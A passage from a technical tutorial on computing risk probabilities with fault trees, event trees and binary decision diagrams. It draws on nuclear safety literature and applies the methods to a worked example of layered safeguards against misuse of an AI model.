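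Using fewer cut sets gives a better lower bound. The probability that at least one of the ten cut sets occurs is no smaller than the probability that at least one of a chosen three occurs, so a lower bound for three also holds for all ten. For three cut sets, the sum of their probabilities minus the sum of their pairwise joint probabilities is 1.08 − 0.432 = 0.648. Adding a fourth lowers the bound to 0.576.

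### A single stack of safeguards

High failure probabilities alone don't cause overshoot. Suppose the company redesigned its safeguards so that the refusal training, the classifier and the monitoring could each stop a campaign alone. Leaving W aside, all three would then have to fail, so the tree would have one minimal cut set, {R, C, M}, with probability 0.252. With only one term, the sum would have no overlap to double-count and would be exact even if each safeguard failed 99% of the time.

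Adding W back gives a second cut set, and the sum becomes 0.302, which is 4% above the exact value of 0.2894. The two cut sets have no event in common, so the min-cut upper bound is exact. The sum overshoots only when more than one route to harm can be open in the same campaign.

An analyst should therefore look at the structure of the tree before its probabilities. If the tree has five safeguards in a row, all of which must fail, the analyst can simply multiply their failure probabilities, although the product may still be badly wrong if the safeguards tend to fail together.

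### Working from the successes

When failures are likely, successes are less common, so the analyst can calculate from successes instead. A minimal path set is a set of safeguards just large enough to prevent harm if all of them work. To find these sets, the analyst swaps the AND and OR gates, replaces each failure with the corresponding success, and expands the tree as before.

In the example, no harm occurs if there is no reachable copy and the safeguards hold. The safeguards hold if the refusal training works, or if the classifier and the monitoring both work. That gives two minimal path sets:

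- no reachable copy, and the refusal training works: 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095
- no reachable copy, and the classifier and monitoring both work: 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.171

Harm occurs when neither path set is fully working. Treating the two as independent gives a lower bound on the probability of harm:

P(harm) ≥ (1 − 0.095) × (1 − 0.171) = 0.7502

This is too low for the same reason that the min-cut upper bound is too high. Both path sets work only if W does not happen, so they tend to work in the same campaigns and together cover fewer campaigns than independent sets would. The true probability must lie between 0.7502 and 0.7750. Many analysts would find that precise enough, given how uncertain the inputs are.

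The method does even better for the ten classifiers. There are ten cut sets but only two path sets, one in which the refusal training works and one in which all ten classifiers work. The two path sets share no event, so the bound equals the exact answer, 0.9 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) = 0.895.

The advantage disappears when failures are rare. If the example's probabilities are divided by a hundred, the path-set bound is 0.00011, less than a fifth of the exact 0.0005987, while the sum of the cut-set probabilities is nearly exact. The number of path sets can also be a problem. If any of ten unrelated pairs of failures can cause harm, preventing it takes one success from each pair, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose those successes.

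Both product bounds assume that basic events are independent. The min-cut upper bound can fall below the true value if two cut sets are mutually exclusive, which can happen when cut sets include safeguards working as well as safeguards failing.

### Overshoot in published models

The total alone often does not show that it is too high. *Method to Calculate Accurate Top Event Probability in a Seismic PSA* (Jung, 2014) illustrates this with two small cases in which event A occurs together with either B or C.

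| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of B and of C | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Min-cut upper bound | 0.00019999 | 0.009975 |
| Exact | 0.000199 | 0.0075 |
| Overshoot of the sum | 0.5% | 33% |

Jung considers the error in Type I negligible and associates it with ordinary plant models. Type II, which Jung links to fires and floods, takes some effort to calculate accurately. A third type has successes in its cut sets. In Type II the sum is only 0.01, so a reviewer who checked whether the total was small would accept it. Using the min-cut upper bound wouldn't reveal the error either, because A is rare and the bound removes just 1% of the double counting.

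Type II has the same structure as the part of the running example that contains R. In both, the probability of the shared event cancels out when the sum is divided by the exact value. In the example, the ratio is (0.4 + 0.7) / 0.82, so the sum is 34% too high whether R is 0.9 or 0.009. Better refusal training would lower the risk but not the percentage error in this part of the sum.

For the system in Epstein and Rauzy, which fails when any three of its six components do, the cut-set probabilities sum to 0.02, while the exact failure probability is 0.01585. Subtracting the probabilities of the pairwise intersections gives 0.01009, so the first two Bonferroni bounds differ by a factor of about two. The min-cut upper bound is 0.0198, only slightly better than the sum, because nearly all the overlap is between cut sets that share one or two events, each with a probability of only 0.1. The product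 bound from the fifteen path sets, one for each choice of four working components, is about 0.0000001, which is too low to be useful.

Results for whole plants are more mixed. In *Comparison of various methods to quantify a fault tree for Seismic PSA*, Han, Park and colleagues (2015) calculated the frequency of core damage from earthquakes of five strengths and compared each shortcut with a simulation. The table gives each result as a multiple of the simulated value. Strength is in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity, and a sequence is one chain of safety-system successes and failures after the earthquake.

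| Strength | Sum | Min-cut bound, sequence by sequence | Min-cut bound, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3g | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 0.5g | 1.46 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7g | 4.16 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 0.9g | 14.17 | 5.83 | 1.08 |
| 1.1g | 32.70 | 8.31 | 1.01 |
| All five | 9.64 | 3.88 | 1.20 |

The middle column is higher than the last because adding the results for separate sequences brings back double counting that the bound would have limited. Some of the excess comes from how these models treat safety systems that work, so the table overstates the effect of overlap alone. The last column rises and then falls, probably because damage is almost certain in the strongest earthquakes, and a bound that cannot exceed 1 can then have only a small error.

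Even so, the min-cut upper bound greatly overestimated the frequency of core damage in the model of the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland. When Zvoncek and Nusbaumer replaced it with a method based on decision diagrams, the calculated frequency fell by 33.5%. The earthquake part fell by 43.2%, whereas the parts for coolant leaks and routine disturbances fell by only about 5%. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer also changed the treatment of working safety systems at the same time, so overlap between cut sets doesn't account for all of these reductions.

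### When to worry

Epstein and Rauzy distrust the sum above 0.01 or when there are many cut sets, and they set the same 0.01 limit for the min-cut upper bound. Han and colleagues are less strict, saying that both methods may be very conservative when event probabilities are above 0.1. The 0.1 in Weglian's tutorial also refers to the min-cut upper bound.

The number of cut sets explains much of the disagreement. Suppose n cut sets share one event, and each also has an event of its own with probability q. The sum divided by the exact value is then nq / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ), which gives these overshoots:

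| Probability q | 2 cut sets | 10 cut sets | 100 cut sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 4.6% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 54% | 900% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 302% | 3,900% |

Limiting basic-event probabilities to 0.1 is reasonable for two overlapping cut sets, but a hundred of them produce a serious error even at 0.01. No single limit on those probabilities can be right for both cases. Epstein and Rauzy's added condition about many cut sets is therefore at least as useful as their numerical limit.

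For AI safeguards, the choice between a limit of 0.01 and one of 0.1 seldom matters, because most defensible failure probabilities against a determined attacker are above both. It could matter for a very good classifier, such as one that fails in 3% of campaigns. That rate is above the stricter limit but below the looser one, so the analyst would have to check how many cut sets include the classifier.

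There is also disagreement about whether the min-cut upper bound is worth using. Collet (1996), in *Some remarks on rare-event approximation*, concluded that its improvement on the sum is negligible. That is right when the sum is small, because the bound is lower than the sum by at most half the sum's square, which is 0.5% of the total for a sum of 0.01. But in the running example the bound reduces the overshoot from 38% to 3%, and in the Korean earthquake model it reduces the result from nearly ten times the simulated value to 1.2 times. Collet's conclusion is therefore sound for the rare failures that the sum was meant for, but unreliable for AI safeguards that are likely to fail.

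### A screening procedure

The following checks go from the cheapest to the most expensive. They assume independent basic events and cut sets made up only of failures.

1. **Look for repeated events.** If there is only one cut set, its probability is the answer. If there are several but no basic event appears in more than one of them, the min-cut upper bound is exact.
2. **Total the pairs.** Divide the total for the pairs by the sum minus that total. If the result is positive, the sum cannot overshoot by a larger fraction than this. For Jung's Type I the limit is 0.5%, and the analyst can keep the sum. For Type II it is 33%, which reveals the problem that the small total hid. If the list is long, calculate a lower bound from the hundred most probable cut sets, which have only 4,950 pairs, and compare the full sum with that.
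3. **Bracket the answer.** If the possible overshoot is too large, calculate the min-cut upper bound and the path-set lower bound. If the decision would be the same at both ends, report the range and stop.
4. **Calculate exactly.** If the decision depends on where in the range the answer lies, or if there are too many path sets to list, use an exact method such as a decision diagram.

For the running example, the second check allows an overshoot of up to 41%, so the analyst runs the third check, which puts the probability of harm between 0.7502 and 0.7750. If the company had decided not to release a model with a probability of harm above 0.5, that range would be enough to rule out release. If the limit were 0.76, the company would need the exact figure, because 0.76 falls inside the range.

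## Event trees in which a safeguard's success is unlikely

An event tree shows the order in which things happen, which a fault tree doesn't. It starts with an initiating event, such as an earthquake or the beginning of an attacker's campaign, followed by a series of questions, usually whether each safeguard works. Each question has a success branch and a failure branch, and a path from the start to one of the ends is called a sequence. Nuclear analysts normally use both trees, calculating the probability of each failure branch with a fault tree.

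In the event tree for the running example, the first question is whether an unprotected copy is reachable, and the later ones are whether the refusal training, the classifier and the monitoring work. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities along its branches.

| Sequence | Outcome | Probability | With every success counted as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy reachable | Harm | 0.05 | 0.05 |
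| No copy, refusal training works | No harm | 0.095 | |
| No copy, refusal training fails, classifier fails | Harm | 0.342 | 0.36 |
| No copy, refusal training fails, classifier works, monitoring fails | Harm | 0.3591 | 0.63 |
| No copy, refusal training fails, classifier and monitoring work | No harm | 0.1539 | |
| **Total for harm** | | **0.7511** | **1.04** |

No two sequences can happen in the same campaign, because they take different branches at some question. Adding the probabilities of the harmful sequences therefore gives the exact total, 0.7511, which matches inclusion-exclusion. The last column leaves out the success probabilities, which turns the sequences back into cut sets, so its total is the rare-event sum again.

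### Counting success as certain

Nuclear software often uses the calculation in the last column. SAPHIRE, the program the NRC uses for its own plant models, does not quantify success branches by default, as Ma and Schroeder (2014) explain in *Event Tree Success Branch Modeling Approaches in SAPHIRE/SPAR*, but uses the delete-term approximation. The program lists the cut sets for the safeguards that fail in a sequence, then deletes any that would also disable a safeguard that works in that sequence. For example, if a broken power supply would disable two pumps, it can't explain a sequence in which only one of them fails.

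The deletion is correct, but the program approximates by leaving out the probability of the success, which amounts to setting it to 1. RiskSpectrum, another widely used program, does the same by default, according to Zvoncek and Nusbaumer.

Omitting a safeguard's success probability is harmless in ordinary plant models. Ma and Schroeder put typical failure probabilities in these models at about 0.001 or less, so the omitted factor is about 0.999 or more. They recommend accounting for success once a failure probability exceeds about 0.05, a threshold they take from an NRC handbook.

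### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose an attacker can seek a harmful answer through a company's chat service (route A) or its interface for software developers (route B). Each route has its own safeguards. The safeguards fail independently, with probability 0.9 on route A and 0.5 on route B. The attacker tries route A first and turns to route B only if route A's safeguards hold.

| Sequence | Exact | Delete-term |
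|---|---|---|
| A fails | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A holds, then B fails | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.5 |
| A holds, then B holds (no harm) | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | not calculated |
| **Total for harm** | **0.95** | **1.4** |

The delete-term figure for "A holds, then B fails" is ten times too high. To see where the ten comes from, let p be the probability that route A fails and q the probability that route B fails. The exact probability of the sequence is (1 − p)q, and the approximation gives q. The ratio is

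q / ((1 − p)q) = 1 / (1 − p)

so the error depends only on the safeguard that works. It is 5% at p = 0.05, a factor of ten at 0.9 and a factor of a hundred at 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. If a sequence contains several independent successes, their factors multiply. Five safeguards that each hold half the time give a factor of 32.

The results of a small test in Park and Jung (2021), *Probability subtraction method for accurate quantification of seismic multi-unit probabilistic safety assessment*, match the formula. When every event in a sequence had the same probability, the delete-term result was too high by 1% at a probability of 0.01, 11% at 0.1, 100% at 0.5 and 900% at 0.9. Park and Jung had already removed the double counting between cut sets, so the error came only from omitting the success probability.

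The approximation overstates the total probability of harm by a smaller factor than it overstates the probability of the sequence. It adds pq to the total, and because pq can't be more than q, the result with two routes is never more than twice the true value. Here it is 47% too high. But a company deciding how much to spend on route B needs the probability of the sequence. Closing route B completely would prevent harm in 5 campaigns out of 100, whereas the delete-term figure is 50.

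If the attacker tries route B first, the second sequence becomes "B holds, then A fails", with an exact probability of 0.45 and a delete-term value of 0.9. The delete-term values still total 1.4, but the approximation now overestimates each sequence by at most a factor of two. The order of the questions therefore affects which sequences look important.

The order also affects what the inputs mean. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which uses event trees to study dams, specifies that each branch probability is conditional on the branches before it. So the 0.5 for route B should be the failure rate among campaigns already stopped on route A. Those campaigns may come from the less capable attackers, and a rate measured on all attackers would then be too high.

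### Successes and failures with a common cause

The factor 1/(1 − p) applies only if the safeguard's success is independent of the failures in the rest of the sequence. In general, the factor is 1 divided by the probability that the safeguard works *given* those failures. If the same basic events contribute to those failures and to the safeguard's own failure, that probability is lower than 1 − p, and the error is larger than the formula gives.

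*Issues and Approaches Regarding Success Terms for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Models* (Knudsen, Smith and Calley, 2022) works through an event tree with three systems, in which every basic event has probability 0.3. In one sequence, the first system works and the other two fail. The first system fails with probability 0.554, so the formula predicts an overestimate by a factor of 2.2. The actual factor is 2.9, because the first system contains one of the components whose failure brings down the second. Over the whole tree, the delete-term total is 0.944 and the exact total is 0.710.

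The effect can be very large. Park and Jung modelled three reactors, two of them twins, on one site in a strong earthquake. They assumed that identical equipment in the twins fails together, so one twin is very unlikely to suffer core damage without the other. For the sequence in which one twin alone is damaged, the usual method gave 0.576 and their more accurate method gave 0.00155, a factor of about 370. If the reactors had failed independently at the same rates, leaving out the successes would have inflated the result by a factor of less than three. For the probability that at least one reactor is damaged, the usual method gave 2.29 and the more accurate method gave 0.627.

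Two AI products that use the same classifier are like the twin reactors. If most techniques that defeat one also defeat the other, the sequence "A holds, then B fails" has a probability below 0.05, and the delete-term figure is more than ten times too high.

The simplest repair is to restore the missing factor, the probability that the safeguard succeeds. Ma and Schroeder advise still deleting the impossible cut sets, then multiplying the remaining ones by this probability. SAPHIRE also has a setting that multiplies without deleting, which can leave impossible combinations in the list. In the tree with three systems, Knudsen and colleagues reduced the total from 0.944 to 0.723 by multiplying each sequence by its own success probability. The remaining error comes largely from the shared components, because the multiplier doesn't account for which failures have already happened.

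They also tried this on a larger plant model, where it changed the results for losses of outside power by only 1% but lowered the earthquake result by 23%. One of the six earthquake strengths accounted for nearly all of that reduction, and the results for the two stronger ones barely changed, so 23% is a poor guide to the reduction in another model.

Subtraction avoids the problem of shared causes. Route B fails either with route A or without it, so

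P(A holds and B fails) = P(B fails) − P(both fail) = 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05.

This is Park and Jung's method. It needs only failure probabilities, but both terms have to be accurate. In *Comparison of Various Quantification Approaches for Seismic PSA*, Han (2023) tested the method sequence by sequence on a large model with approximate terms, and some of the probabilities came out negative.

### Carrying successes through the logic

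Another remedy is to write the successes into the cut sets. Analysts call this negate-down, because the program pushes the "not" in "the safeguard does not fail" down to the basic events. If a safeguard fails when either of two parts fails, it works only when both parts work, so the program adds both successes to each cut set. If the safeguard fails only when both parts fail, it works when either part works, so the program has to make two copies of each cut set and add one part's success to each copy.

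Adding the probabilities of overlapping cut sets counts the overlap twice. In the third type of model in Jung, one component fails while at least one of two others works, and every failure probability is 0.01. Each of the two cut sets has probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so their sum is 0.0198. The exact value is 0.009999, because the two other components nearly always both work and the cut sets are almost the same event. The sum is 98% too high and the min-cut upper bound is 97% too high, even though the only likely events in the model are successes.

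The delete-term approximation would have given 0.01 here, which is almost exactly right. When failures are rare, writing out the successes and then adding the cut sets is much less accurate than ignoring the successes. The comparison changes as failures become likely. The table shows three values for the probability that at least one of two independent parts works, when each fails with probability p.

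| p | Delete-term: 1 | Negate-down, then add: 2(1 − p) | Exact: 1 − p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

At 0.9, negate-down followed by addition is only 5% too high, and the delete-term value is more than five times too high.

*Insights gained from applying negate-down during quantification for seismic probabilistic safety assessment* (Kim and Kim, 2022) describes the same two opposed effects in earthquake models. Negate-down lowers the probability of each cut set by multiplying it by the chance of success, but it can raise the total by increasing the number of cut sets. The paper illustrates both effects with a small event tree in which one safeguard has two redundant parts. The figures are yearly frequencies of core damage, for an initiating event that happens once in ten years on average.

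| Failure probability of each part | Success branches | Sum | Min-cut upper bound | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Deleted | 0.0510 | 0.0439 | 0.0439 |
| 0.1 | Carried through | 0.0520 | 0.0443 | 0.0439 |
| 0.2 | Deleted | 0.0540 | 0.0456 | 0.0456 |
| 0.2 | Carried through | 0.0526 | 0.0443 | 0.0456 |

Including the successes in the calculation raised both estimates when the parts failed with probability 0.1 and lowered both when they failed with probability 0.2. In the last row, the min-cut upper bound is 3% *below* the exact value.

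### When the upper bound is too low

The min-cut upper bound is too high when cut sets share a failure, because it subtracts too little for their overlap. If one cut set contains a safeguard's failure and another contains its success, the two cut sets can't occur together. The formula still subtracts an overlap for them, so the result can be too low.

The route "A fails" has probability 0.9, and the route "A holds, then B fails" has probability 0.05. The formula gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905, but the true probability of harm is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. An analyst who trusted the formula would think that the safeguards stop 9.5% of campaigns, when they stop 5%.

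The error is larger in the running example. The formula gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.658 × 0.6409 = 0.599 for the three harmful sequences in the event tree, which is 20% too low. Its result for the three cut sets made up of failures was 3% too high.

The formula's result is always at least 63% of the true probability. This is because the formula gives at least 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of the cut-set probabilities, and S is never less than the true probability. Even so, a company that has promised to keep the probability of harm below some level could exceed that level by a wide margin.

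Specialists know about this problem. Epstein and Rauzy allow the min-cut upper bound only for expressions without negation, and Han, in 2024 work on partial diagrams, advises adding the cut sets' probabilities when many of the cut sets contain successes. The sum can't be an underestimate if the list of cut sets is complete, and it is exact if no two cut sets can occur together.

A program can avoid overlap by splitting the successes into "the first part works" or "the first part fails and the second works", instead of "the first part works" or "the second part works". Kim and Kim (2022), in *A study of quantification for seismic probabilistic safety assessment*, give an example in which ordinary negate-down raised the sum from 0.02 to 0.03, and the split without overlap brought it down to 0.019, the correct value to two figures.

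### Exact arithmetic on the wrong cut sets

An exact calculation can still give a wrong answer if its list of harmful sequences omits the safeguards' successes. Suppose that getting past route A leads to harm only if account monitoring also fails, with probability 0.7, and that an attacker whose account is closed never tries route B. The harmful sequences are "A fails, monitoring fails", with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and "A holds, B fails", with probability 0.05, so the true total is 0.68.

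The delete-term approximation reduces the second sequence to "B fails". The exact probability that at least one of the two remaining cut sets occurs is 1 − 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.815. This is 0.135 too high because it counts campaigns in which route A fails, the monitoring works and route B would have failed if the attacker had tried it. Kim and Kim identify the same extra term in their first paper and note that it vanishes when every failure of route A leads to harm. The earlier version of the example met that condition, so an exact calculation on "A fails" and "B fails" does give 0.95 there.

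### Working through an event tree

An analyst should first write out every success branch with its probability. Nuclear software may leave success out by default, so the analyst should check how the program treats it before using any results. RiskSpectrum, for example, has an alternative setting that estimates the probability of each success.

The analyst then adds up the probabilities of all the sequences, including the harmless ones, and checks that the total is 1. The harmless sequences have to be calculated separately, because subtracting the harmful ones from 1 guarantees that the total will be 1. Suppose route A failed with probability 0.4 and route B with probability 0.3. The delete-term total for harm would be 0.7, which looks plausible although the true value is 0.58. Adding the 0.42 for campaigns in which both routes hold gives 1.12, which is above 1 and so reveals the mistake.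 The check can't detect a wrong input, because the two branches of a question add up to 1 whatever probability the analyst assigns to failure.

Any sequence that involves a likely failure needs an exact calculation. This includes sequences in which the unreliable safeguard works, since those have the largest relative errors. Ma and Schroeder's limit of 0.05 is a reasonable threshold if the safeguards share no basic events, because leaving out one success probability then raises the estimate by about 5%. If they do share basic events, the sequence needs an exact calculation even below that limit.

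## Exact calculation with disjoint products and binary decision diagrams

The analyst can avoid double counting by rewriting the cut sets so that no two can occur in the same campaign. Adding their probabilities then gives the exact answer.

To do this, the analyst puts the cut sets in some order and adds a condition to each one, that none of the earlier cut sets has occurred. In the running example, with {W} first, then {R, M}, then {R, C}, the calculation is:

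- W happens: 0.05
- W does not happen, but R and M do: 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.5985
- W and M do not happen, but R and C do: 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.1026

The three terms add up to 0.7511. Analysts call them disjoint products because any two of them include opposite outcomes for at least one event, so they can't both describe the same campaign. If {R, C} had come before {R, M}, the terms would have been 0.05, 0.342 and 0.3591, which are the probabilities of the harmful sequences in the event tree.

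The extra condition is sometimes harder to write down. Suppose that harm occurs if safeguards A and B both fail, or if D and E both fail. {D, E} then counts only when A and B have not both failed. This gives two products for {D, E}, one for when A works and one for when A fails but B works. A third unrelated pair of safeguards would need four products and a fourth pair eight, so ten pairs would need 1,023 products in total.

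Most of that list is repetition. If at least one of A and B worked, the rest of the calculation is the same regardless of which worked. A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores that remaining calculation once, so it needs only twenty nodes for ten pairs.

### Shannon's expansion

Binary decision diagrams use a formula that Claude Shannon published in 1938 in a study of relay circuits. For any basic event x,

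P(harm) = P(x) × P(harm if x happens) + (1 − P(x)) × P(harm if x does not happen)

Each of the two conditional probabilities belongs to a smaller fault tree without x. The analyst applies the formula to another event in each smaller tree and continues until no events are left and the outcome is certain. Like the earlier calculations, this one treats the basic events as independent.

In the running example, we test the events in the order W, R, M, C. Testing all four every time would give a tree with fifteen tests and sixteen endings. *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Nusbaumer, 2007) gives two rules for shrinking such a tree. The deletion rule removes any test whose two results lead to the same place. The merging rule combines two tests of the same event into one if each result leads to the same place from both tests.

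If W happens, harm is certain, so the deletion rule removes the seven tests that follow. If neither W nor R happens, there is no harm, so the rule removes three more tests. If R and M both happen, harm occurs whatever the classifier does, so the rule removes one test of C. Four tests remain, and the merging rule reduces the sixteen endings to two, "harm" and "no harm". The table describes the finished diagram.

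| Node | If the event happens | If it does not | Probability of harm from this node |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Harm | Go to R | 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.738 = 0.7511 |
| R | Go to M | No harm | 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.738 |
| M | Harm | Go to C | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 |
| C | Harm | No harm | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 |

The analyst fills in the last column from the bottom, because each value depends on the one below it. The three paths through the diagram that end in harm are the three disjoint products. No two of these paths can both occur, because they separate at a node where the event happens on one path and doesn't on the other.

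The merging rule matters more in other trees. Epstein and Rauzy describe a system that fails when any three of its six components fail. It has twenty minimal cut sets, so the full inclusion-exclusion formula has more than a million terms, but the diagram has twelve nodes. At any point in the testing, only the number of components that have failed so far (zero to two) and the number that have worked (zero to three) matter, so all paths that reach the same two counts share a node.

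### How a program builds the diagram

Programs build the diagram from the bottom of the fault tree, because drawing the full decision tree and then shrinking it would be infeasible for a large model. They start with a one-node diagram for each basic event and combine the diagrams gate by gate. To combine two diagrams, the program compares their top events and puts the one that comes earlier in the chosen order at the top of the result. It then combines what is left of the two diagrams if that event happens, and does the same for the case where it doesn't.

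In the running example, the program first joins C and M with an OR gate. M comes before C in the order, so M goes on top. If M happens, the back-up has failed. Otherwise, it has failed only if C happens. The program then applies the AND gate, which puts R above this diagram, and the top OR gate, which puts W above R. The finished diagram has the same four nodes.

According to Nusbaumer, the program should store the result for every pair of nodes it combines and look it up if the same pair comes up again. The number of steps to combine two diagrams is then at most the product of their sizes. Without the stored results, the number of steps could grow exponentially.

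For a given order, a fault tree has exactly one fully reduced diagram. If two analysts have drawn the same product's safeguards differently, reviewers can build the reduced diagram for each tree, using the same order, and check whether the two match.

The diagram can also be used to list the minimal cut sets. For each path that ends in harm, the program lists the events that happened along it. When the diagram tests the events in the order W, R, M, C, this gives {W}, {R, M} and {R, C}. Some other orders give lists with unnecessary events. For example, if the diagram tests C first and W second, one path gives {C, W}, although W is enough by itself. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes a further step that removes these unnecessary events.

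### When the diagram is unnecessary

The running example can be solved exactly without a diagram. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) explains that an analyst can calculate a fault tree's probability from the bottom up, one gate at a time, if no event or gate feeds into more than one gate. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the inputs. At an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each input does not occur and subtracts the product from 1.

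Their example is a road trip that fails if both the phone and the car fail, where the car fails if either the engine or the battery does. With failure probabilities of 0.8 for the phone, 0.1 for the engine and 0.4 for the battery, the car fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 and the trip fails with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368. The same method works when failure probabilities are high, and for the running example it gives 0.82, 0.738 and finally 0.7511.

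The method gives the wrong result when an event appears in two places. Suppose a company offers two models, each with its own refusal training that fails with probability 0.9, and passes both models' answers through one output classifier that fails with probability 0.4. An attacker tries both models and needs an answer from only one. The probability of harm from each model alone is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. An analyst working gate by gate would combine these into 1 − 0.64² = 0.590.

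That result is about 50% too high because it treats the classifier's failure for one model as independent of its failure for the other, when both are the same event. Shannon's expansion avoids this error by testing the classifier first. If it works, no harm occurs. If it fails, harm occurs unless both models' refusal training holds, so the probability of harm is 0.4 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.396.

An analyst would probably spot one shared classifier and redraw the tree so that the classifier appears only once. With thirty events, several of them shared, letting a program build the binary decision diagram is safer.

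### Making an event certain or impossible

Analysts can use the existing diagram to calculate what would happen if a safeguard were perfect or absent. They set the probability that the safeguard fails to 0 or 1 and recalculate the last column.

If the classifier event C is certain, the value at node C rises to 1, the values at M and R become 1 and 0.9, and the probability of harm is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.905. If C is impossible, the value at node C is 0, the values at M and R are 0.7 and 0.63, and the probability of harm is 0.6485.

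| Event | Probability of harm if certain | Probability of harm if impossible |
|---|---|---|
| W, unprotected copy reachable | 1 | 0.738 |
| R, refusal training fails | 0.829 | 0.05 |
| M, account monitoring fails | 0.905 | 0.392 |
| C, output classifier fails | 0.905 | 0.6485 |

If C were certain, the cut-set probabilities would sum to 1.58, so the sum can't be used for this purpose. The table also provides a check on the arithmetic. In any row, multiplying the two values by the probabilities that the event does and doesn't happen, respectively, and adding the results must give 0.7511 again. For C, the calculation is 0.4 × 0.905 + 0.6 × 0.6485.

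The difference between the two columns is called Birnbaum importance, and the analyst can calculate it more quickly by multiplying the probability of reaching the event's node by the difference between the values on its two branches. A campaign reaches node C if W does not happen, R does and M does not, which has probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.2565. The branches from C have the values 1 and 0, so C's Birnbaum importance is also 0.2565, which agrees with 0.905 − 0.6485. If several nodes test the same event, the analyst adds up their results.

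The shape of the diagram doesn't depend on the probabilities, so an analyst who is unsure whether the classifier fails in 3% or 40% of campaigns can build the diagram once and evaluate it for both values and many in between.

### The order of the tests

Every order gives the same probability, but the order can change the size of the diagram. In the running example, the order W, R, M, C needs four nodes, while C, W, R, M needs six because the diagram needs separate tests of W and R for campaigns in which the classifier fails and campaigns in which it works.

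The effect can be enormous in large models. Nusbaumer illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Randal Bryant. In terms of safeguards, there are several routes to harm, each with its own filter and monitor, which must both fail for harm to occur by that route. One order tests the filter and monitor for the first route, then those for the second, and so on. Another tests all the filters before any of the monitors.

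| Routes | Basic events | Nodes, route by route | Nodes, all filters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 62 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 2,097,150 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 2,147,483,646 |

When the program tests route by route, only whether both safeguards in a pair have failed matters after that pair. If it tests all the filters first, the rest of the calculation depends on which filters failed. Ten routes give 1,024 combinations of working and failed filters, and the program can't merge any of them because each leaves a different set of monitors that could still let harm through.

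For some trees, the size of the diagram grows exponentially with the number of events, whatever the order. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) points out that finding the best order is also NP-hard, which means that no known method finds it quickly for every tree. Programs therefore use rules of thumb to choose an order.

A common way to order the basic events is depth-first. The program follows each branch of the fault tree to the bottom before starting on the next, and lists the basic events in the order it meets them. This tends to keep events from the same part of the system together. It gives the good order for the filters and monitors. For the running example it gives W, R, C, M, which also needs only four nodes. The program can instead list the events level by level from the top of the tree. Basgöze and colleagues show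 a tree with five basic events that needs six nodes in the level-by-level order and seven in the depth-first order. In their larger tests the choice of order made little difference to most trees, but one tree exceeded the time or memory limit in the level-by-level order and not in the depth-first order.

Jimenez-Roa and colleagues list other approaches, including ranking events by their place in the tree's structure and using a neural network to choose between rules.

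A program can also improve the order after it has started. In a technique called sifting, the program moves one event up and down the order while the others stay in place, leaves that event where the diagram is smallest, and then does the same with the next event. Nusbaumer used this and related techniques on two emergency cooling systems at the Leibstadt nuclear plant. The depth-first order had given diagrams with 64,534 and 189,753 nodes, which the techniques reduced to 2,310 and 14,232.

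### Exact results for nuclear models

Binary decision diagrams came from computer science. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues credit the idea to Lee in 1959, and Bryant published efficient algorithms for combining the diagrams in 1986. According to Basgöze and colleagues, the first applications to fault trees were by Antoine Rauzy and by Coudert and Madre, both in 1993. For some years after that, full models of nuclear plants were too large to solve this way. Without exact results, analysts couldn't measure how wrong their usual approximations were on a real model.

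Epstein and Rauzy published one of the first such comparisons in 2005. They used a model of how a Japanese nuclear plant would respond to losing its outside power supply. The model had 181 accident sequences, the largest with 1,128 gates and 1,700 basic events. They calculated each sequence exactly with a decision diagram and compared the result with RiskSpectrum's cut-set calculation.

Epstein presented the results to an advisory committee in October 2007, as recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007). The cut-set result was too low for 53 of the 181 sequences and too high for the other 128. These counts include even very small differences, but nine results were between 50% and 100% too low. A committee member also asked whether the fifteen sequences that were off by 100% to 300% were so improbable that the error hardly mattered, but Epstein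 couldn't remember.

The two calculations gave different rankings of the sequences by frequency. The paper also found errors in the ranking of components, though to a lesser extent.

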